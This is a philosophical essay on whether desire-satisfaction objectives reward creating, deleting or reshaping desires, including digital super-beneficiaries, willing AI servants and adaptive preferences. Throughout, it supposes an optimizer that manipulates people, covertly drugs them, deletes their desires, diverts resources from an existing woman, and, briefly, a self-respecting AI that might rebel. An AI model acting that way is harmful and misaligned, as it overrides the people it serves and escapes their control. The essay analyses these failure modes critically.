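Whether the drug is good for you depends on whether a person gains anything by acquiring a new desire and then satisfying it. In Parfit's case, neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. You would have preferred not to become addicted and you always regret it, but only mildly, since the main nuisance is having to carry the drug around. Suppose the regret has strength 3 each day and the morning desire has strength 10. If we add the strengths of satisfied desires and subtract those of frustrated ones, the drug raises your score by 7 points a day, or 2,555 a year, but Parfit thinks it does you no good.

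In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) discusses an example from the philosopher Christoph Fehige that involves no addiction. In it, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. We do not seem to have done her a favor, and we could just as well have done neither.

Other new desires seem good for people. Dietz borrows from Heathwood the example of introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish that he comes to love. The friend didn't want it beforehand, and may even have preferred to stick with what he knew. Someone who doubts that new desires benefit us can answer that the friend already wanted to enjoy his weekends, and the hobby gave him a way to do it. That explains many cases, but not why it seems good for a person who cares about almost nothing to start caring about something.

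### The proactive and reactive views

In 1989 the political philosopher Brian Barry suggested that people who value desire satisfaction could be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". He was answering Rawls's complaint that such people must be ready to adopt any new aims that promise more satisfaction. Barry agreed that this follows if the goal is for people to have as many satisfied desires as possible, but he thought it more plausible that the goal is to satisfy the wants people actually have.

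Dietz calls these two positions the proactive and the reactive view. On the proactive view, a person benefits from acquiring a new desire that is then satisfied. On the reactive view, she benefits only when desires she already has are satisfied.

An optimizer built on the proactive view would create new desires whenever that raised the score more than satisfying old ones. It would also make the new desires as strong as possible and direct them at things that take no resources to satisfy. Zinke imagines people who want above all that the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, if it did, or that the number of fish in the Amazon is even. The optimizer would then need resources only to change people's minds.

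The proactive view nevertheless explains why dying young seems so bad. A carefree teenager may have no significant desires about her life at forty, and a newborn has none. If only existing desires count, dying tonight would do either of them little harm, yet it seems to deprive them of decades of things they would have come to want and would have got. The view also treats benefits and harms symmetrically. Giving someone a desire she can never satisfy plausibly harms her, so one would expect giving her a desire she can satisfy to benefit her.

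A supporter of the reactive view can say that the optimizer is cheating. We are supposed to fit our beliefs to the world and the world to our desires. Someone who believes that his lawn is wet, finds it dry and hoses it down has not become better at forming beliefs. Giving yourself desires that are already satisfied seems wrong in the same way. The philosopher Connie Rosati adds that what is good for a person must suit her. Hypnosis, brain surgery or religious indoctrination could make her care about many things, but Rosati would say that "she has been made to fit them".

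Dietz also points out that, on the proactive view, satisfied desires are good for you whether or not you want more of them, much as hedonists think pleasure is. This is awkward for anyone who chose preference satisfaction as a machine's goal to avoid deciding what is good for other people. Even if Kate doesn't want the pill, the proactive view implies that swallowing it would be good for her if her new desire is strong enough to outweigh her objection.

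### The hypnotist and the book

The reactive view is easier to state as a slogan than as a scoring rule. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Dietz argues that any good theory should agree with two judgments about her.

Dietz's principle of Post-Acquisition Benefit is that once a woman has been hypnotized into wanting a book, getting it makes her better off. However she came by the desire, she now has a reason to buy the book, and her friends have a reason to give it to her. Bystander Benefit extends this to someone who knows the hypnosis will happen but cannot affect it. If he orders the book today so that it arrives in time, he benefits her too, even though she doesn't want it yet.

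Both judgments seem right, and Dietz thinks that even supporters of the reactive view should accept them. But they appear to imply that the new desire counts like any other, so creating and satisfying it adds to her well-being. Here are the scores for the three outcomes, first on the usual rule and then on a rule that gives satisfied desires no value.

| Outcome | Satisfied 1, frustrated −1 | Satisfied 0, frustrated −1 |
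|---|---|---|
| No hypnosis, no book | 0 | 0 |
| Hypnosis, no book | −1 | −1 |
| Hypnosis and the book | 1 | 0 |

Dietz's principles require the bottom row to score higher than the middle row, and the reactive view requires the bottom row to score no higher than the top row. If a satisfied desire is worth a and a frustrated one is worth −b, these requirements are a > −b and a ≤ 0. So a rule that scores all desires alike, and gives the same answer regardless of who asks or when, can meet both requirements only by giving satisfied desires no positive value.

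### Antifrustrationism

Setting a to zero gives antifrustrationism, the view that a frustrated preference is bad but a satisfied one is no better than having no preference. *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige, 1998) argues for this view at length. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." Singer describes the idea as a ledger, in which creating an unsatisfied preference adds a debit and satisfying it only cancels that debit. On this view, the woman who wants *The Song of Roland* gains from getting the book because it cancels a debit, but she would have been just as well off if the hypnotist had left her alone.

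Fehige acknowledges that his view is very pessimistic. If you got everything you ever wanted, your life would be no better for you than never having been born, and a single unsatisfied desire would make it worse than that. Fehige accepts this, as does David Benatar, a philosopher known for his pessimism. Dietz expects many people to hesitate to follow Fehige, and notes that nothing in the case for the reactive view suggested such a low opinion of life. A person can object to hypnosis without thinking that her satisfied desires are worth nothing.

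An optimizer built on antifrustrationism would not give anyone Parfit's drug or Kate's pill just to create desires it could satisfy, but it would still have a strong reason to remove desires. In the earlier example, 100 people had 1,000 desires between them and the optimizer could satisfy only 100. If each frustrated desire counts as −1 and each satisfied one as 0, the total is −900 when the optimizer leaves people's desires unchanged. If it can delete all of a person's desires using 4 units, it can raise the total to 0 with 400 units. Giving each person ten new, easily satisfied desires, as it did before, would add nothing to the total.

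The highest possible score is 0, and a world in which nobody wants anything always gets it. A world full of people who have everything they want also scores 0, but a single unsatisfied desire would put it below an empty planet. With 5,000 units, enough to satisfy all 1,000 desires, the optimizer would be indifferent between satisfying them and deleting them, though most of us would not be.

Dietz also objects that antifrustrationism isn't really reactive. It replaces a good to collect with an evil to avoid, and both apply to a person whether or not she cares about them. That seems right, and it explains the deletions. An optimizer that only minimizes frustrated desires is no more responsive to what people want than one that only maximizes satisfied desires.

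### Counting only some desires

The alternative is to give satisfied desires positive value but exclude some of them. One option is to exclude desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis, but then the woman's book would do her no good even after she had come to want it. Another is to count only the desires a person would endorse on informed reflection. Dietz doubts that this helps, because the woman might well endorse her love of medieval poetry once she had it.

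On a view called actualism, we judge every course of events, including those that never happen, by the desires the person actually has. Suppose the hypnotist does his work and then buys the book. The woman actually wants it, so the gift benefits her. But the hypnosis doesn't, because buying her the book without hypnotizing her would have satisfied the same actual desire. This is hard to believe, because it implies that without the hypnosis she would have benefited from a book she didn't want. The philosopher Eden Lin points out that, by the same reasoning, a person could count as well off in a world where all the desires she had there were frustrated.

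Under actualism, whether an option is better for you can also depend on whether you choose it. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new life in another city, with new friends and a new career. None of it appeals to you now, but a pill will gradually make you want it and stop missing your old life. Actualism implies that the new life is better than your old one if you accept the offer and worse if you refuse.

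An optimizer could therefore give you the pill or withhold it, and either choice would rate best by the desires you had afterward. Designers can hardly rely on such an objective to prevent manipulation, because manipulation would rate well by the desires it produced.

Heathwood judges each life by the desires a person has in that life, and concludes that his life would be better for him if he took the pill. He would still refuse it, and he doesn't think this would be irrational. A person can take that position because he doesn't always have to do what is best for himself, but an optimizer that maximizes Heathwood's measure of well-being would secretly give him the pill.

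### Counting only present desires

Hibbard's objective, which has models of today's people rate a simulated future, comes close to counting only the desires people have when the choice is made. A view that counts only those desires gives the hypnotist no reason to make the woman want the book, since nobody wants it yet. Once she does want it, her desire counts and he should buy it for her. The view therefore agrees with Post-Acquisition Benefit. But it also has an odd consequence: a statement about how well her whole life goes can be false on Monday and true on Tuesday without any change in what happens to her.

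The view that only present desires count conflicts with Bystander Benefit. The man who orders the book before the woman wants it is acting for a desire that doesn't exist yet, so on this view he does her no good. The view also has trouble explaining ordinary prudence, since it is good for you to save money that you will want at seventy, even if you don't care about that now. An optimizer that counted only present desires would change people's desires only if doing so served some present desire. But it would also fail to provide for future desires that it could easily foresee, unless somebody already cared about them.

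### Ignoring the desires that depend on one's own choice

For Dietz, the difference between the hypnotist and the bystander is that the hypnotist decides whether the woman's desire for the book will exist. Both act before she wants the book, so timing can't be the reason to ignore her desire in one case and count it in the other. Under Dietz's proposal, choice-relative desire satisfactionism, satisfying a desire benefits a person, from the point of view of a given evaluator at a given time, only if the existence of the desire doesn't depend on what that evaluator does then.

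When the hypnotist is deciding whether to hypnotize her, her desire depends on his choice, so he must ignore it. The bystander can't affect the desire, so he may count it and order the book. After the hypnosis, the desire no longer depends on anyone's choice, and the hypnotist should count it too. The rule therefore gives all the answers Dietz wanted for the people making these choices.

Dietz nevertheless thinks the view has serious drawbacks. It makes how well a woman's life goes depend on who is judging it and when. Since people differ in how much they can influence her, her sister and a stranger could know all the same facts, disagree about how well her life is going, and both be right. The bystander must also regard the hypnosis as good for her, because it adds a satisfied desire that he couldn't have prevented. So must the woman herself, if she has no say in whether it happens. She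 should then look forward to the hypnosis as a benefit even though the hypnotist should not see it as one, which is a strange implication for a view meant to respect her autonomy.

As an objective for a machine, the rule has some appeal, because the machine is always the one choosing. It would get no credit for desires it was about to create, but would still have to serve those that other people or its own past actions had created. However, the more power the machine has, the fewer future desires it can count under the rule. A system that plans a school's lessons affects much of what the pupils will later want. It would have no reason to save for violins that they will want only if it schedules music. Once they wanted violins, it would have a reason to buy them but might not have the money.

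Dietz states the rule for benefits only. If the system applied it to harms too, it would ignore the frustration of any desire it was about to create. It would then count nothing against making the whole class long for a book that nobody will write.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey avoids the disagreement between the sister and the stranger by discussing reasons instead of well-being. In his view, you have a reason of self-interest to do something if it promotes what you would want whether or not you did it. Dorsey imagines an athlete who could pursue his Olympic dreams with mixed success, or take a pill and want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily manage. Dorsey grants that the pill would make the athlete better off, but says that the athlete has no such reason to take it and that being content with shuffleboard would be "a terrible tragedy".

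Dietz replies that it is odd to say something would make the athlete better off if it would be a tragedy for him. This is a serious problem for a theory of self-interest, but it matters less to an engineer, who needs a rule for what the machine should do. The engineer could tell the machine to serve only the desires that people would have regardless of what it did. The problem with the violins would remain, though, and the rule would sometimes forbid what is better for people by Dorsey's measure.

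### Preferences about one's life as a whole

Parfit answers the drug case by changing which preferences we add up. He calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's desires about her life or her states of mind. He prefers a global theory, which counts only her preferences about her life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would rather not be an addict. This is a global preference, and you already took each morning's desire for the drug into account in forming it, so counting those desires separately would be a mistake.

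Parfit first considers a simpler repair, which is to ignore any desire that you have a second-order preference not to have. This handles the drug example but gives the wrong result for pain. Someone in agony wants very badly to be out of that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since a state that she didn't mind would not be painful. If we ignored the desire, we would have to conclude that her agony can't be bad for her.

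Parfit supports the global theory with another case. You can have fifty wonderful years, full of love and achievement, or a life that is barely worth living but goes on indefinitely, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied desires, enough dull days must eventually outweigh the fifty years. Parfit would prefer the fifty years whichever life he led, so the global theory ranks them higher. An optimizer can always raise a summative score by supplying more small, easy satisfactions.

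Heathwood defends the dull life with a chain of comparisons. Doubling the length of the wonderful life while making each year only 95 percent as good seems to be an improvement, and so does repeating the change. After 14 steps, the life lasts 819,200 years and each year is still about half as good as at the start. Further steps lead to the life that is barely worth living. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last life must be the best. Most people will accept the early steps more readily than the last ones.

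Heathwood also finds the idea of a global preference unclear. The wish to become a philosopher shapes a life but isn't about the whole of it. And if a preference counts as global when it is about part of a life considered as a whole, then a preference about this morning's injection seems to count too.

Heathwood's main reply is that the drug case can't happen as Parfit describes it. You strongly want the injection, you know you are getting it, and you go on wanting it while it happens. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience that you want while you are having it is pleasant, so the injections would be pleasant. They also do no harm, so Heathwood thinks "addiction" is the wrong word, because psychologists use it for habits that cause distress or serious trouble. He compares the drug to coffee that a friend has taught you to love and that you can get every morning. You still wish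 you were free of the drug, but he compares that wish to the guilt that people with a strict religious upbringing can feel about innocent pleasures.

This is a good reply to Parfit, and it makes the injections look much less sinister. It doesn't help with Kate if she never sees the tree, because she then takes no pleasure in its being red. It also still allows the optimizer to give people whatever cravings are easiest to satisfy, as long as it can keep satisfying them.

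The global theory would stop the optimizer from doing that, but only while people's global preferences stay the same. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man who loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking could take a pill that makes him abandon them all and read science obsessively and happily for the rest of his life. By assumption, he would then be better off on every general measure of satisfaction, including how well his life as a whole matched what he wanted from it. An optimizer with such a pill would score higher under the global theory by giving it to him. This might even be easier than changing local preferences, since the optimizer would have to change only a few large preferences instead of thousands of small ones.

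St. Jules thinks the pill would be worse for the man if he doesn't want to take it. Arneson was less troubled, and wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. St. Jules would count only the attitudes people have now, or only those they would have whatever we chose, or use some other rule that gives no credit for creating new attitudes. A compromise would give some weight to existing attachments and some to total satisfaction, so that the optimizer could alter a person only if the gain passed a threshold. St. Jules rejects this because it still imposes too much on people. Someone would also have to set the threshold, and the man's preferences can't determine it, because he would want it higher before taking the pill than after.

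## Creating new beings that are easy to satisfy

An optimizer can create new beings whose desires are easy to satisfy instead of changing what existing people want. Before they exist, these beings have no desires that the optimizer could frustrate, including a desire to be left alone. Whether creating them raises the score depends on whose preferences the score includes.

### The total view and the prior-existence view

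Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, distinguishes two positions. On the total view, we should maximize the total over everyone who ends up existing, even if the best way to do that is to create new beings. On the prior-existence view, we count only those who will exist whatever we decide, which can include future children whose existence doesn't depend on our decision.

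Suppose an optimizer has 1,000 units of resources. It can satisfy 10 desires of a woman who already exists, at 100 units each, or it can create 1,000 simple minds with one desire each, using 1 unit to build each mind and satisfy its desire. If all the desires are equally strong, the minds count for 1,000 points on the total view and the woman for 10, so the optimizer should build the minds. On the prior-existence view, the minds count for nothing because they will exist only if the optimizer builds them, so it should help the woman.

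On the total view, the woman's objections would hardly matter, since her wish not to be passed over would need a weight of more than 990 to change the result. Giving the optimizer more resources wouldn't help her either. When it could only alter existing people, it had no reason to do so once it had enough resources to satisfy everyone. But it can always use more resources to build another mind. Since satisfying one of the woman's desires takes a hundred times the resources needed to satisfy one of a new mind's, the optimizer would even have a reason to take the resources that keep her alive.

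If simple minds count for less than people, the woman in this example comes first when each mind has less than a hundredth of her weight. But if each had a thousandth of her weight and needed only a thousandth of a unit, the optimizer could build a million of them and score 1,000 again. Discussing human extinction in *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) suggest that people who find the prior-existence view more plausible but might be wrong could compromise by giving a possible future life, say, 10 percent of the value of a similar existing one. With that weighting, the thousand minds still beat the woman by 100 to 10.

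### Replaceability

Philosophers first argued about this when discussing whether to eat meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig "has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since farmers would not breed pigs that nobody wanted to eat. On this argument, the life of the next pig makes up for the death of the last one. Singer calls this the replaceability argument, and on the total view it seems to apply to people too.

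Singer wanted to accept that some animals are replaceable but deny that persons are. In the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979), he tentatively suggested applying the total view to beings that aren't self-aware and the prior-existence view to those that are. He later dropped this combination and tried to draw the same line using only preferences. A being with no idea of its own future can't want to go on living, so killing it painlessly doesn't frustrate that desire, and another equally happy animal can make up for the lost pleasure. A person usually does want to go on living, and somebody else's birth doesn't satisfy that desire.

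In a review of the first edition of Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why, if the aim is to maximize satisfied preferences, new preferences can't outweigh an existing person's desire to live. An optimizer that creates easily satisfied minds reasons the same way. Singer replied that creating a preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels that debit. He saw that this would make it wrong to have even a very happy child, since nobody gets everything they want. By the third edition, he had therefore added values that don't depend on preferences, such as pleasure. According to *The Empty Universe* (2011), a blog post on that edition, he compared a universe without sentient life, one full of people, and one with as much happy sheep life as possible, and chose the one full of people.

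McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the added values undermine Singer's protection for persons. On the revised view, having a child can be permissible because the good things in her life outweigh the desires she will never satisfy. But then the good things in enough new lives should also outweigh one person's frustrated desire to live. Singer could prevent this by giving preferences absolute priority over other values, but no amount of love or pleasure would then make up for the child's unsatisfied desires, and having her would be wrong again.

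This seems to me a decisive objection.

 

In a reply to commentators published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer had already agreed that credits can outweigh debits. He insisted only that creating one equally good life doesn't balance a killing. This answers Stephen's argument, which replaces each pig with one other, but it doesn't rule out an optimizer that creates a thousand new lives for each one it ends.

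McMahan also rejects an argument from Parfit that Singer uses against the prior-existence view. In it, a pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would cure a defect in her fetus. Another woman conceives a child with the same defect, although by waiting three months she could have had a different child without it. Singer thinks both women act equally wrongly, which suggests that the lives of people we might create matter. McMahan replies that each woman has one child whatever she does, whereas replacement means creating someone instead of nobody. Suppose we can either save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create a person who will live to 60. Both choices add sixty years of life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons for each.

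Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who aims to maximize pleasure instead of satisfied preferences. McMahan thinks this change doesn't affect whether persons are replaceable, because that depends on whether a theory counts the beings it tells us to create. He protects persons with a moral constraint against killing them, because he accepts that creating enough new beings would otherwise justify it.

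### Beings whose desires will be frustrated

The prior-existence view prevents the thousand minds' desires from outweighing the woman's, but it also makes it hard to object to creating a miserable being. The optimizer could build a mind that works well because it desperately wants to finish a task that never ends. That mind would exist only if the optimizer built it, so its frustration would not count. If its work would satisfy even one desire of an existing person, the optimizer should build it under this view. Both Singer and McMahan reject the view partly for this reason.

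We could count the frustrated desires of new beings but not their satisfied ones. Then a child who gets 99 of the 100 things she wants counts as a loss of 1, which brings back the objection to having happy children. Counting only new lives that are bad on balance would be better, though this treats a life with slightly more satisfaction than frustration as no loss.

The prior-existence view also ignores more people as the optimizer becomes more powerful. Singer points out that a climate policy changes where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which children they have. After a few centuries, the people alive will be different from those who would have lived under another policy. Every large decision by a machine that runs the economy would have almost the same effect. The machine could use up resources that later generations will need without counting this as a loss, because those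 particular people would not otherwise have existed. Dietz's rule about desires has the same problem.

### Digital minds that need very little

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe beings much like the simple minds in the example. They use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Nozick had earlier imagined "utility monsters", who gain more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Software could make such beings practical, because it is easy to copy and may become much cheaper to run than it is to feed and house a human. A fast digital mind might also experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

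Under a preference theory, the easiest way to create satisfied minds is to give them undemanding desires. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a desire that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone press a particular red button at least once. If a preference is just a state that helps explain goal-directed behavior, these minds may not need to be conscious to have preferences.

Some philosophers would not count unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. Others count only desires that a being endorses, or that come with feelings such as joy. But designers could probably meet these conditions by making minds that want friendship and knowledge, endorse wanting them, and can get them in virtual reality with few resources. Making minds with superhumanly strong preferences is harder, because multiplying every number on a mind's utility scale by a million doesn't make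 it want anything more strongly.

Copies raise a further problem because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or the same person running twice. Suppose a thousand identical minds want the red button pressed. Pressing it adds 1,000 to the score if they count as a thousand people, but only 1 if they count as one person. If they counted as one, an optimizer could raise the score by giving each mind a slightly different desire, so someone would have to decide how different two minds must be to count separately. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Dividing a person's weight in the score the same way would remove the reward for copying, but it would be unfair to copies who went on to lead separate lives.

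*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish two ways of outweighing humans. A single being may do so by using resources very efficiently, or many beings may do so only because of their number. The distinction matters to someone who thinks that many small benefits can't add up to outweigh a large one, but it makes no difference to an optimizer that adds up satisfied desires.

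The prior-existence view gives humans no protection once such beings exist. If somebody else builds the thousand minds, and each wants something new every day that takes 1 unit to provide, the optimizer must count those desires too and will again serve the minds before the woman. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian would then give the minds everything and let humanity perish, unless humans were still useful.

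Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. With 10 million units, the woman's share would be 1,000, enough to satisfy all ten of her desires, and the total score would still be about 99.99 percent of the maximum. With only 1,000 units, her share would be a tenth of a unit, which would satisfy none of them. The compromise therefore depends on the enormous wealth that they expect digital minds to create. It also has to be imposed from outside the objective, because maximizing the total rules out losing even 0.01 percent of it. Shulman and Bostrom defend the compromise as a hedge against moral error and a way to avoid conflict.

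They suggest making it last by creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it. They ask whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent, and note that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences.

### Beings designed to want to serve

A robot that loves doing laundry satisfies two desires with each load, its own and its owner's. When the optimizer decides whether to build the robot, both desires count on the total view, but only the owner's counts on the prior-existence view. The owner's desire alone may still be enough reason to build it.

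Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building robots that want to serve us, even if they are as intelligent as we are and count as persons. He imagines one that finds the smell of clean clothes intensely rewarding and arrives at your home hoping to do some washing. He argues that this robot is not a slave, because it isn't working against its will and would be free to go if it ever changed its mind. His defense covers only robots that have these desires from the start. He thinks it would be wrong to rewrite an existing person's desires against her will.

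The usual objection is that if we may build robots that love laundry, we may also engineer humans who love it, like the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen shares the feeling that engineering such humans would be wrong but doubts that anyone can explain why in a way that also applies to robots. A robot has only the function we give it, so building it can't thwart a natural function, as engineering a human might. If a life of laundry is poorer than a life of philosophy, that is a reason not to turn a philosopher into a launderer, but the robot would not otherwise have been a philosopher. Building it only adds a contented life to the world, and Petersen doesn't think the world gets worse with each new dolphin, whose pleasures are simpler still. He admits that this reasoning leads toward what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living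 would be better than ten billion excellent ones.

Petersen's argument is less convincing when the engineer could use the same resources to build a robot with wider interests. The engineer is then choosing between two possible lives, and by Petersen's own account should prefer the better one. But a preference theory may well rank the life of the robot that wants to do laundry higher, because clean clothes are easier to provide than answers to philosophical questions.

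In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) reply with a case from a Douglas Adams novel. A talking cow comes to a restaurant table, recommends its own rump, and is offended when a diner orders salad. It has the abilities that would make it the diners' equal, yet it values its life less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its creators for giving it too little self-respect. They think an AI with the moral status of a human should appreciate its own worth and have time to explore values other than those its makers chose.

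Schwitzgebel and Garza find a conscious space probe harder to judge. It wakes up in orbit and flies joyfully into the Sun on a valuable three-day scientific mission. They compare it with a second probe that grows up, goes to school, considers other ways of life and then chooses the same mission for the same reasons. By launch, the two probes could have identical desires and satisfy them equally well, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think the second probe's choice is more fully its own. Adding up the desires each probe satisfies on its mission would not reveal this difference.

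Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creating willing servants would impair their autonomy, roughly their ability to govern themselves, even if they were happy, free to leave, and never did anything immoral. A servant that vacuums only because its owner wants a clean room has no goals independent of the owner's. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who devotes herself entirely to what her husband wants. This objection doesn't apply to Petersen's robot, which wants clean laundry for its own sake. But Bales also objects to makers choosing a servant's desires to serve their own interests, and this objection does apply to the robot.

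A defender of servitude can say that the robot is no worse off, since otherwise it would not exist. Bales answers that an action can be wrong without making anyone worse off. A husband shouldn't secretly change his wife's restaurant order to something healthier, even if she ends up no worse off. A couple shouldn't have a child to sell it into slavery, even if the child's life would be worth living. The slavery case supports Bales less than it seems to, because an enslaved child would presumably want to be free, unlike the willing servant. Bales claims only that we have strong reasons against creating willing servants, and acknowledges that he may be projecting human concerns onto them.

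### Whether a preference theory can object

A preference theory gives grounds for objecting to the creation of some servants. A robot that wants only to please its owner will have nothing left to want when he dies, and one that wants only to do laundry will be frustrated if people switch to disposable clothes. These are good reasons to give servants several interests, or desires that will stay easy to satisfy all their lives, but they don't count against creating servants who will always get what they want.

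The theory can also count the preferences of people who object to a servant class. But then the servants would be acceptable wherever nobody objected, and it might be easier for an optimizer to change the objectors' minds than to do without the servants.

St. Jules takes a more principled approach in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, treating killing someone and creating a happier replacement as an extreme form of changing a person's attitudes. The reactive view is neutral about creating satisfied preferences, so it gives us no reason to replace people or change their attitudes for its own sake. An optimizer that followed this view would not fill the world with minds that want fourteen stars. It could still build the laundry robot, though, because the robot's owner wants the laundry done.

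The objections from self-respect and autonomy therefore appeal to something other than anyone's preferences. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, accepts this. He grants that a world of delighted AI slaves would probably look good to a classical utilitarian, and says that people who can't condemn it under their theory should change the theory. The drawback of his alternative, AI with proper self-respect, is that it would sometimes put its own interests before ours and might rebel if we treated it badly enough. He would rather we built no AI persons than reliably obedient ones. Petersen, who is a utilitarian, would keep the theory and question our revulsion. The parties' preferences can't settle this disagreement, because the owners and the servants both want the arrangement.

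## Desires that shrink to fit what is available

People can also end up wanting very little without anyone having designed them that way. In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes at the top of a trellis but can't reach them, so he says they are too green. The social theorist Jon Elster (2016) calls this adaptive preference formation in *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983. A person forms an adaptive preference when she responds to restricted options by no longer wanting what is out of reach.

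Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to raise a problem for utilitarians. If we keep the grapes from the fox, utilitarians see no loss of welfare, because he thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will never get them, so we can hardly use his preferences to justify keeping them from him. La Fontaine defends the fox by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining, and it may well have been, but the fox still doesn't have the food he needs.

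Suppose Rosa wants to live in the city but can't afford it, and after two years in a village she no longer wants to. Her new preference is adaptive in Elster's sense if it came about without her control or awareness. Elster distinguishes this from several similar changes, which Nussbaum lists in *Women and Human Development*. If Rosa spent a month in the city and found that she couldn't sleep there, she learned something, and a cheap apartment probably wouldn't revive the desire. Adaptive preferences reverse more easily, so that people prefer the city while they live in the city and the country while they live in the country. If she set out to love village life, that is deliberate character planning, which Stoics and Buddhists recommend. If she signs a ten-year lease in the village so that she can't give in to temptation, that is precommitment. If she convinces herself that city air is poisonous,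 that is wishful thinking, which changes her beliefs about the city rather than her desires. The fox in the fable seems closer to this, since he may like ripe grapes as much as ever. If her landlord works on her until she wants to stay, that is manipulation.

Rosa might also just be resigned, meaning she would still move tomorrow if she could but has stopped looking at advertisements. To a neighbor, resignation and adaptation look the same, because either way she doesn't complain. Under an objective that counts satisfied preferences, finding her an apartment raises the score if she is resigned, because it satisfies a desire, but adds nothing if she has adapted.

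### Deprivation without complaint

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. None of this struck her as wrong, and she didn't waste time wishing for anything else. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government program reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterward they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

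A third woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She always thought the abuse was bad and wanted it to end, but she took it to be part of a woman's lot, which sounds more like resignation. On Nussbaum's account, she lacked the idea that her husband was violating her rights. She later left him and now helps other women report violence to the police. An objective based on preferences would have given a reason to protect Vasanti all along, but little reason to raise Jayamma's wages.

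The economist Sen (1987) explains in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* why such acceptance makes sense for the person. People who see no prospect of change avoid much disappointment by taking pleasure in small mercies and "cutting desires to shape". Their deprivation then hardly shows in a measure of happiness or satisfied desire, although they are as underfed and overworked as before. Sen compares this with facts that don't depend on people's attitudes. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while India had about 93. At the average African ratio, about 30 million more women would have been alive in India. Yet observers often reported that a rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer about her family's welfare instead.

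Sen adds that low expectations can make the deprivation worse. Members of a household cooperate but also have conflicting interests over food, medical care and work. Someone who attaches little value to her own well-being tends to get a smaller share, which lowers her expectations further.

The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, when Bengal had just been through a severe famine. This is probably the survey that Lal and Seal (1949) published as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Nussbaum reports the numbers that Sen took from it in another work: 45.6 percent of the widowers ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two answers. Widows in India tend to get less food and worse health care, so one would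 have expected the opposite. The men were used to being looked after and may have felt the loss keenly, which could explain part of the gap.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Nussbaum infers from how widows generally fare that these widows were in poor health. They may have been younger than the widowers, or less willing to complain to an official. More importantly, the health ratings don't measure preferences. A widow who calls her health good may still want to be healthier, so the figures are stronger evidence against relying on people's reports of how they are than against satisfying their desires.

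A defender of the desire theory can say something similar about the women in Andhra Pradesh. Most of us want clean water without ever yearning for it. If these women would have chosen clean water over dirty water whenever they had both, they arguably preferred it all along, and lacking it frustrated their preferences even though they didn't feel frustrated. Once they had the improvements, they would not have chosen to go back, which supports this reading. But this defense doesn't help a machine that has to learn preferences from what people say and do, because before the program these women weren't asking for clean water and had no occasion to choose it.

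### What is wrong with adapting

Elster objects to how adaptive preferences form. They result from a process the person is unaware of, whereas she has reflected on her autonomous preferences and chosen or at least endorsed them. He proposes a test, which Nussbaum quotes: if I want to do something, and am free to do it and free not to do it, then necessity can't have shaped my want. He also suggests measuring a person's autonomy by how many things he wants to do but is not free to do.

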